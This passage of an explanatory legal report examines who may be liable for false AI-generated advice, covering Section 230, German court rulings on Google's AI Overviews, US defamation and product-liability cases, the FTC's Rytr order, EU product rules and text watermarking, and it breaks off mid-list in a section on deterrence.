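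**Whether Section 230 applies depends on the claim and on what the AI does.** The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that courts have considered claims about the design of AI systems without discussing Section 230. The injured man might argue that Google should not have built a system that answers questions about drug interactions without asking for the person's medical history. That claim does not obviously treat Google as the publisher of anyone's article. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a judge held that a platform could use generative AI to moderate users' posts and keep its protection.

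Some AI companies have not raised Section 230 as a defence. Character.AI, for example, did not rely on it in a suit over one of its chatbots, according to Fortune (2025).

The result of the material contribution test depends on the type of mistake. When a summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and no cited page contained that advice, Google could not say that someone else had supplied it. If a page says that two medicines are safe together only under a doctor's supervision and the summary drops that condition, Google has changed the meaning much as an editor would by deleting "not". In the pharmacy-leaflet case, *Hardin v. PDX*, the California court denied PDX Section 230 protection for much the same reason, although another company had written the leaflet.

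In the two-medicines example, however, the publisher's article already contained the false statement, and the summary repeated it accurately. Google could argue that it chose the words but contributed nothing to the error. The man could reply that Google presented an obscure page's claim as its own answer. He might also cite a ruling against LiveRamp, which compiled and sold files on individuals. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports that the court treated LiveRamp as the content provider of those files because it was at least partly responsible for creating them. A company can therefore be treated as a content provider for assembling other people's facts into a new document.

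The view that Section 230 doesn't protect new text seems the strongest for most summaries, because the model determines what they include and leave out. A court might still protect Google when a summary closely follows a single page. That would reward Google for copying its sources faithfully, even when they are wrong. Grounding and accuracy were only weakly linked in the Northwestern audit, so this incentive would probably do little to make the advice safer.

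Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so Google would also have to prove that the information came from someone else. The link beside the sentence would not prove this, so Google would need records of which snippets the model received, and perhaps an expert to explain whether the model used them.

### A defence that companies may have to take to trial

Courts often call Section 230 an immunity, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit gave the word a narrower meaning. The ruling came in litigation over thousands of lawsuits that accuse Meta of making Facebook and Instagram addictive and failing to protect young users. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed at once.

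In American federal courts, a party normally has to wait for the final judgment before it appeals. Judges make an exception for immunity from suit, which is a right not to face trial, because a defendant who had to wait until after the trial would lose that right. The exception doesn't cover a defence to liability, because an appeals court can still reverse a wrong judgment after the trial. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, so Meta had to wait for the final judgment before appealing.

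Meta cited a clause in Section 230 that "no cause of action may be brought" under conflicting state law. The judges read the clause as a rule about which state laws give way to federal law, not as a grant of immunity from suit. They noted that Congress grants such immunity explicitly when it intends to, as it did for suppliers of certain medical products in public health emergencies. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

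Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. The ruling matters when a judge refuses to dismiss. The company can ask for permission to appeal early, but the trial judge may say no, as happened to Meta earlier in the same litigation. The company may then spend years handing over documents and preparing for trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 should have ended the case.

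In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope expects small services to delete lawful posts to avoid that expense. She notes that the full Ninth Circuit said in the Roommates.com case that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". Masnick, in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), also considers early dismissal the statute's main benefit. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, describes the ruling as a blow to the tech giants in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

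The critics have a good point about a volunteer-run forum where patients compare treatments, because one lawsuit could close it. Google, however, can afford to defend its summaries. The ruling could be very useful to the injured man because, if a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit let his claim proceed, he could demand Google's copy of the answer and the list of pages it was based on before Google had any automatic right to appeal.

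### Proposals to change the statute

In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from Section 230's protection. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Ninth Circuit listed the statute's exceptions in its August 2026 ruling, and AI was not among them.

Under Hawley's bill, Google could not have used Section 230 to defend a summary, even if it closely paraphrased its source. The injured man would still have had to prove negligence. The bill might also have removed the defence from ordinary hosts that used a model to filter other people's posts, because it applied whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service's use of generative AI.

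Miers has since suggested a change in the opposite direction. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she predicts that the law will eventually need a new immunity for text that a user and a model produce together. She finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. That reasoning would not obviously protect Google from liability to the man with the bad back, who only typed a question into a search engine.

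## Court rulings on false statements in AI search summaries

American lawyers are still debating whether Section 230 covers AI search summaries, but between September 2025 and June 2026, German courts in Frankfurt, Munich and Berlin each decided whether Google had to stop showing certain summaries. All three cases were applications for an interim injunction, a quick order that applies until a court can hear the full dispute.

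### Frankfurt: a summary about surgery

In 2025, an AI Overview about penis enlargement said that surgeons cut off the internal part of the penis and shift it outwards. Surgeons actually cut the ligaments that hold that part in place and leave the erectile tissue intact. A group of plastic surgeons feared the description would frighten patients away and asked the Frankfurt Regional Court to stop Google from showing it.

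The applicants relied on German competition law, which forbids a dominant company from unreasonably obstructing other businesses. The court rejected their application on September 10, 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The judges read the summary as a whole and found it was not false, because the bullet points after the alarming sentence explained that surgeons only loosen the ligaments.

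Although the surgeons lost, the judges accepted much of their legal argument. They thought a false summary could unreasonably obstruct a business, since people who read summaries are less likely to click on the links below. They said health information must meet particularly strict standards of accuracy and clarity. They also doubted Google's claim that it couldn't influence what its model wrote, and did not accept that the summary was merely other people's information. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* concludes that companies can now use competition law against false AI text, although no company has yet won on that basis.

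The Frankfurt approach would help Google if a summary said that two medicines were safe together and made an exception for people on blood thinners in the next line, but not if the exception appeared only on a linked page.

### Munich: publishers linked to scams

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publishing house. The AI summary for that search began with "Yes" and said that the company was known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and told readers how to protect themselves. It also falsely connected the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with disreputable companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

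The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

German law lets the victim of a false statement seek a court order against anyone responsible for it, even if they were not careless. But it distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility, and courts have long treated conventional search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list (Vetrugno, 2026, *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*). These search engines therefore have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation.

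On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for the summary and granted most of the requested injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court called the summary Google's own statement, mainly because it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages (LG München I, 2026). Google's model had also evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and only Google could influence the algorithms.

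Google argued that it deserved the same leniency as an ordinary search engine. The judges replied that people need search engines to find their way around the internet but can manage without AI summaries. Google also can't easily check whether someone else's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it used.

The judges left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. But they refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. Such a limit would have left the publishers with almost no remedy, since they could not sue the law firm for something it never wrote. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search engines than the question of authorship.

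By the time of the ruling, Google's summaries had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with one of the disreputable companies. The judges still thought an injunction was necessary because Google had not signed a binding promise and its software might produce the same claims again.

### Berlin: imitation perfumes

Four days later, the Berlin Regional Court II ruled for Google in a case about "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. When users asked for imitations of a particular brand, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed sellers and linked to their websites. A perfume company argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote the imitations.

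Under EU trademark law, a company infringes a trademark only if it controls the use of the mark and uses it in its own commercial communication. LG Berlin II (2026) found that Google did neither. The court thought a reasonably attentive user would recognize the AI summaries as merely a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create its own content. In its view, the content depended on what others had published and how well that matched the question, and Google had no decisive influence over it.

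The perfume company's unfair competition claim failed too. The judges did not regard a search engine and a perfume seller as competitors, and Google earned nothing from the links in the summaries, although it showed paid advertisements above some of them.

### How far the facts explain the split

| | Frankfurt | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Plastic surgeons | Two publishers | A perfume company |
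| Area of law | Abuse of a dominant position | Business reputation | Trademarks and unfair competition |
| Problem with the summary | One misleading sentence, corrected in the same text | Claims that no source contained | Brand names next to imitations |
| Whose content was it? | Not simply other people's | Google's own | Other people's, in a new format |
| Result | Google won | Google lost on most points | Google won |

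*KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the Munich and Berlin rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. The Munich summary invented connections and gave advice, while the Berlin summaries largely matched the search results below them. The legal questions also differed. A judge could find that Google wrote a sentence containing a perfume's name and still find that it was not using the name to sell anything.

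These differences can explain why Google lost one case and won the other, but the judges also disagreed about how the same product works. The Munich judges held that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges found that Google did not steer the content. The Berlin judges also said users would see a summary as a collection of search results even if it did not refer to its sources. The Munich judges thought it read as a complete answer that gave people no reason to check.

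The Munich view on control is more convincing. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out that Google chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how to structure and display the answers. Google has also hidden or switched off some summaries. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because a company liable for every generated sentence might block too much. That risk is a reason to limit Google's liability, but it doesn't show that Google lacks control.

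The Munich ruling would easily cover the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages contained. Answers that the cited pages don't support may be common. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which found that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers in AI Overviews.

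The two-medicines summary is a harder case because it accurately repeats a false article. Read narrowly, the Munich ruling would not cover it, since the judges based their decision mainly on claims that were missing from the sources. But they also held Google responsible for some accusations that may have come from customer reviews, because its model had reworded them. By that reasoning, the false sentence about the medicines would also be Google's own statement. A court that followed the Berlin ruling would be more likely to treat the summary as the publisher's article in a new format.

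### Appeals and the EU's shield for intermediaries

Google told The Decoder on June 11 that the Munich ruling was not yet final. The next day it said it planned to appeal, according to an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which the Utah Independent republished as *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of an appeal ruling in any of the three cases. Appeals in interim proceedings can go no further than a higher regional court, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice could settle the disagreement only if someone brought a full lawsuit.

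The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for what its users store, as long as the service doesn't know the material is illegal or removes it promptly after finding out. This protection is weaker than Section 230, which can apply even after a complaint. The Munich judges held that Google could not use the EU protection because the summary was Google's own content. They added that the protection would not have ruled out an injunction anyway, because the act allows national courts to order a service to stop an infringement.

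The hosting protection matters more to someone who wants damages. If a court treated the two-medicines summary as other people's content and applied the hosting rules, Google would be liable only if it knew about the error and left it online. The first person injured would probably get nothing from Google, because a patient usually discovers this kind of mistake by falling ill. A later victim might have a claim if someone had reported the error by then.

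The Berlin ruling did not decide this point. The trademark claim failed before the shield became relevant, and the perfume company had expressly said that its case was not about whether Google ignored a complaint.

### Defamation cases in the United States

American courts have dealt with false AI statements mainly under defamation law, which covers false statements to others that harm someone's reputation. The two most prominent rulings concern chatbots and similar AI tools, but both address defences that Google could use for its summaries.

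*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence.

The judge in *Walters* asked whether a reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact in that context, and whether the journalist actually did. The evidence showed that ChatGPT's users had seen warnings about possible errors. Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. He pointed out that the company knew its model could generate made-up information and still promoted it as a research tool, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect this particular falsehood. OpenAI also presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters could not show that a careful company would have done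 more.

Google relied on *Walters* when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware. Starbuck listed 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. The court refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

The ruling settles very little about AI. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. Judge Adams therefore provisionally accepted Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not seek dismissal under Section 230.

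The most useful part of the ruling concerns notice. Because the parties treated Starbuck as a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that those responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He had complained publicly as early as 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements. Adams held that these complaints could support his case, although Starbuck will have to prove what the letters said and who read them. The claim in *Walters* failed partly because nobody at OpenAI had such a warning.

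In the third case, which is directly about search, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025 over a false AI-generated claim that the state's attorney general was suing it (reported briefly by PPC Land). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Google is liable. If the court treats Wolf River as a private business and not a public figure, the company may have to prove only that Google was careless. The case would then be a better guide than *Starbuck* to how judges assess care in building a summary system.

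### What a disclaimer can do

Courts have reached very different conclusions about warnings like the one on Google's help page, and about what users already know.

| Case | What the company relied on | How the court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Warnings that users of ChatGPT had seen | It helped defeat the claim |
| *Starbuck* | Warnings that Google says accompany its AI tools | Left for later, because there was no evidence of who had seen what |
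| Munich | Links to sources, and users' general caution about AI | Rejected |
| Berlin | Users' understanding that a summary comes from other websites | Accepted, and no disclaimer was necessary |

In response to the argument that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, the Munich judges compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges did not rule on the effect of a clear written warning, although PPC Land reads the ruling as a rejection of Google's "AI" label. A prominent warning beside the text might have made a difference, since the judges remarked that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

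They added that if everyone treated AI summaries as unreliable and checked each link, the feature would lose much of its value. This is a strong point against Google, which can't reasonably promote a summary as a quick answer and also expect people to do the research themselves. Pew Research Center found that people rarely click on a summary's links, which suggests that most don't do that research. The court that ruled against the Aesthetify clinic was also unpersuaded by the argument that people know chatbots make mistakes.

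The Georgia and Munich rulings differ partly in their evidence. The Georgia judge knew who had read the false statement and what that person thought of it, while the Munich judges considered an ordinary reader in a hurry. Such a reader is much more like the man with the bad back than like a journalist checking a story.

A disclaimer also has a different effect in a defamation case, where the victim's reputation may not suffer if the disclaimer stops people from believing the accusation. A patient who has taken two medicines because of a summary evidently did believe it. A court would then have to decide whether his trust was reasonable and whether the warning was a sufficient precaution. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would be a weak precaution because it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, and a warning on a help page would be weaker still if he never opened the page.

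### Why these cases do little for a misled reader

The claimants in these cases were people or businesses that summaries or chatbots had described, or businesses that feared losing customers, and none had followed bad advice. The Frankfurt case comes closest to medical advice, but the surgeons sued over lost business, and a patient could not have used the same claim to recover damages for an injury.

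This leaves some dangerous errors without an obvious claimant. A painkiller's manufacturer would have a reason to sue if a summary falsely said that the drug caused strokes. A false statement that the drug was safe with blood thinners would defame nobody and might even increase sales, so only the injured patient would have a strong reason to go to court.

The patient would also need to prove more than the Munich publishers did. They obtained an injunction without proving that Google had been careless, and Google had to show that its most damaging factual claims were true. The section of the German Civil Code they relied on also protects people's bodies and health, so an injured patient could use it too. But to get damages, he would normally have to prove both that Google was at fault and that the summary caused his bleeding. A saver misled about a tax-free allowance would find it harder to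 claim, because that section does not generally cover purely financial losses.

An American patient would still have to establish a duty of care. Defamation law, by contrast, lets people sue over a false statement about them even if they had no prior relationship with the speaker.

The patient could still use parts of these rulings. The Munich court's reasoning about authorship would support arguing that Google can't blame the pages it summarized, though American judges don't have to follow it. Complaints like Starbuck's letters could also help. If a doctor or patients' charity had told Google about the false sentence and Google had left it up, someone injured later would have evidence that Google knew of the danger.

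## The liability of companies that make models and writing tools

The man in the two-medicines example could also sue the company whose tool wrote the article. Its software composed the false sentence, although the company didn't choose the topic, post the page or show it to him, and may never have heard of the website. The closest American precedent on whether a toolmaker is responsible for its customers' text is an FTC case involving product reviews, in which the agency reached opposite conclusions about a year apart.

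### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for emails, blogs, articles, advertisements and other text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, unlimited text cost $29 a month, and Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. From April 2021, one template generated customer reviews. The user chose a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts.

The drafts often contained details the user had not supplied. When someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote that the reviewer's dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Twenty-four subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

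The FTC charged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods. The shops knew the labels were false, but the company was still responsible because it had given them the means to cheat shoppers. The FTC also charged that selling an unlimited supply of fake reviews was an unfair practice, likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they could not avoid.

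Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of December 16, 2024 barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews. Rytr paid nothing and had already withdrawn its review template. The order did not cover its templates for blogs and articles, so a publisher could have kept using Rytr to write about medicines.

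Two of the five commissioners dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson argued that the FTC's theory would also make manufacturers of pencils, printers and word processors liable, since someone could use any of them to write a false review. He accepted that a company could be liable for selling a tool with no honest use, but said a customer could use Rytr's tool to draft an honest review. He also thought the case threatened free speech, because it punished a company for a product that helps people write.

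Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected mainly that the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted any of the drafts. She also thought the agency had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who reads a draft about shedding might remember that her own dog's shedding has got worse, and say so in her review.

Holyoak's point about evidence is stronger than Ferguson's comparison with pencils. A pencil can't add claims of its own, such as one about a dog's coat. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg later treated language allegedly added by Meta's advertising tool as Meta's own creation.

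By December 2025 Ferguson chaired the FTC, and the White House had told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. According to the FTC, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology because someone might misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty".

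### What a tool-maker has to know

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive: the supplier wrote the deceptive marketing material itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the FTC Act. The FTC found that the volume of reviews generated with Rytr did not prove the third, because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew customers were publishing the reviews or using them illegally.

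That reading of the figures is generous, since nobody has personal experience of 83,000 house moves. But in an older case, *Waltham Watch*, the court was satisfied by proof that a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to another company, knew that the company was using the name to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

Suppose a seller of herbal capsules uses an AI writing tool to produce its product pages. The FTC's test would probably give these results for the tool's vendor:

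| What the vendor does or knows | Is it likely to be liable? |
|---|---|
| It knows that its tool sometimes makes false medical statements | No |
| It sees that the seller has generated thousands of pages | No, without evidence of how the seller uses them |
| It writes a template stating that doctors recommend the capsules, which is untrue | Yes, because it created the deceptive material |
| Its only product is a generator of fake doctors' endorsements | Yes, because the product is inherently deceptive |
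| It receives proof that the seller's pages contain false safety claims, and keeps generating more of them | Yes, because it has reason to know |

Under the test, the FTC has little power to act against the vendor over the two-medicines article, however much the vendor knew. A supplier is liable only if its customer is breaking the FTC Act, and a publisher that earns its money from unrelated display advertisements probably isn't breaking it.

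The vendor's own advertising is easier to challenge. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, and according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would take comments until the end of the month. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that under the proposal, a wrong answer would not necessarily break the law by itself, but misrepresenting how often wrong answers occur could. A vendor that promised "medically accurate articles" without testing them would be taking a legal risk even if all its customers were honest.

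The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *No More Rytr's Block*, reads the FTC's 2025 order as largely rejecting liability for the makers of neutral tools. This position is FTC policy, which a later commission could change, and it doesn't prevent an injured person from suing under state law.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Strict product liability does not depend on what the maker knew, but it applies only to products. The leading American ruling on whether an AI app is a product came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. Her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with the app's characters.

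In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products. But Garcia had also complained that the app was designed without age checks or a way for users to exclude indecent content, and with characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from such design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

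She relied partly on a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which someone hit by a driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The claim concerned how the app worked and did not require any of the information it gave the driver to be false.

Conway also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and the specialized computing that the app needed. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially helps to build the component into a product and its involvement makes the product defective. The developer of a model inside a writing tool is in a similar position to Google, but if it only sells the vendor the same access it sells everyone else, it will be hard to show that it helped design the tool.

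On negligence, Conway found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty of care at that stage. Tool-makers will resist extending that reasoning. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder for a writing-tool vendor to make, because it expects its customers to publish articles.

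Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let the company raise that right but was "not prepared" to hold so early in the case that the output was speech. No higher court reviewed her decision. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope".

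The ruling would help the injured man only if he could describe the false sentence as a design problem. He might argue that the tool should have checked its text against a database of drug interactions, or refused to write about medicines in bulk. The vendor would reply that its product's only fault was the content of one sentence. The objection is serious because the design faults in *Garcia* did not depend on whether any statement was true. If the lack of a fact-checker counts as a design defect, lawyers could present almost any false statement as one, and the exception for ideas and expression would rarely apply.

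### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled part of this question with Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, and its introduction adds that this applies "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage". An online writing tool is therefore a product, just as a program on a disk is, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer.

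Under the same passage, information is not "to be considered a product", so product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This preserves the result in *KRONE*, where the newspaper was not liable for its horseradish advice.

The date the tool went on the market may matter as much as the definition. If the publisher generated its article with a tool that was already on the market in November 2026, the old rules would normally apply, even if the man fell ill in 2027. A substantial change to the tool after December 9, 2026 could bring the changed version under the new rules.

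The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a saver misled about a tax allowance or a tenant who lost a dispute over a deposit would have no claim under it, even if the software was defective.

### Whether a false sentence is a defect

The directive does not state whether an error in a language model's output counts as wrong information or as a defect in the software, but the distinction is clearer in simpler cases. If an e-book gives the wrong dose of a medicine and a reading app displays the page correctly, the error is in the information, and the app is not defective. A hospital's dosing program that adds up a patient's figures wrongly is defective, even though its only output is a number on a screen.

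A language model resembles both the e-book and the dosing program. Like the e-book, it gives people sentences to read. But no author put the false sentence into the model, which calculated it as the dosing program calculated its number. The directive's introduction also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The comparison with the dosing program is therefore more convincing when the model generates a new falsehood. When a model accurately repeats a false web page, its maker has a better argument that the error was only information.

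The man faces a further difficulty because he never used the writing tool. By the time he searched, its output was ordinary text on a website, which appears to be the content of a digital file. He could answer that he is suing over the software, not the file. If an engineering program miscalculates the strength of a beam, the drawing it produces is also information, but someone injured when the roof collapses should still be able to sue over the program. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to prose.

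One false sentence would not prove that a writing tool is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and people can't reasonably expect a general writing tool never to make a mistake. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it, so a tool sold with a template for "drug interaction guides" would have to meet a higher standard than one sold for marketing emails.

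The man would get some help proving his case. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once he has presented a plausible claim. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused his harm, the court can presume what he shows to be likely, unless the maker disproves it.

### A withdrawn directive and unfinished bills

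In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have covered claims based on fault, such as negligence, against companies that use AI as well as those that make it. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the injury.

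In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European who wants to sue the publisher for carelessness, or the tool-maker for a financial loss, therefore has to rely on national law.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. That would settle whether software is a product, but courts would still have to decide when a false sentence makes an AI system defective. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

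Several newer proposals overlap with it:

- Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act to help third parties bring lawsuits against the companies that develop AI, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The injured man is such a third party, but Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the legislation as only a draft.
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their bill would not cover wrong advice.
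- Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

The Senate draft could help the man by creating a federal duty of care, if he could sue for a breach of it. But negligence and product liability are mostly state law, and he could have fewer claims than he has now if Congress overrode those state rules for AI without replacing them.

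### Contract terms

Tool-makers also use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, required users to check the accuracy of its output, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 and the fees the user had paid over the previous 12 months. If a writing-tool vendor charging $29 a month used the same cap, a publisher that had to compensate the injured man could recover at most $348 from the vendor.

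Such terms don't bind the man, who never agreed to them. In the pharmacy-leaflet case, Safeway's promise to cover PDX's losses affected which company would ultimately pay, but not whether Kathleen Hardin could sue PDX. The new EU directive goes further and prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

The terms could still help the vendor in a negligence case. The vendor could argue that it told the publisher to check every article and had no reason to expect the publisher to leave forty thousand unread. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor also advertised "publish 1,000 articles a day with one click". A court should give more weight to how the vendor expected people to use the product than to a clause few of them read.

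### Proving which model wrote a page

A claim against a tool-maker fails if nobody can show that its tool wrote the article. AI detectors are of little use for this because they usually estimate only whether a model wrote a text, not which model, and He and Govindan's test sites showed that they make mistakes even about that. DiResta explains that the FTC took action against Workado, the seller of one detector, because it had promoted the product for general use although the underlying model was trained mainly on academic writing.

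A watermark is more promising because the model's developer can put it there deliberately. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words each time it chooses the next one. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate a score:

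z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green words, T is the total number of words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word passage contains 130 green words. Chance alone would produce about 100, so the score is 30 ÷ √50, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 passages without the watermark would score that high. Since each developer can keep its own key, a match could also point to a particular company.

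The method needs a reasonable amount of text. If the false sentence has 12 words and eight are green, the score is only 1.2, which could easily be chance. So the whole article would have to carry the watermark, and a publisher can weaken it by having another model rewrite the page. Google has built a different watermark, SynthID, into Gemini's text. It acknowledges that SynthID works less well on factual answers, where the model has fewer words to choose from, and on thoroughly rewritten or translated text. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

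The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The mark doesn't have to name the company that made the model.

Ordinary business records are likely to be better evidence. The publisher's invoices would show which writing tool it paid for, and its website software may have logged when the text arrived. The vendor would know which model it was using that day. But these records may not last. OpenAI's standard practice has been to delete business customers' prompts and outputs after about 30 days, and an article can stay online for years before it harms anyone.

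If the publisher had used several tools and kept no records, the man might rely on *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California case from 1980. Women harmed by a drug that their mothers had taken decades earlier could not discover which company had made it, so the court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. But those companies had all sold the same drug, whereas two language models can give different answers to the same question. The model that wrote the false sentence may have been the only one that would have made that error.

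## Whether liability would reduce inaccurate advice

Even if the injured man identifies the model that wrote the article and a court makes its developer pay his hospital bill, other searchers are safer only if someone also changes how the articles and summaries are produced. Liability could lead to that change because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists call this effect deterrence.

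The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, expressed the company's decision as a formula. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care is the one that minimizes

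x + p(x)L

which is the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. A company that always has to pay L will choose that level, because it bears both costs.

Applied to AI-written advice, the argument for liability has four premises:

1. The company that pays can prevent errors for less than the harm they cause.
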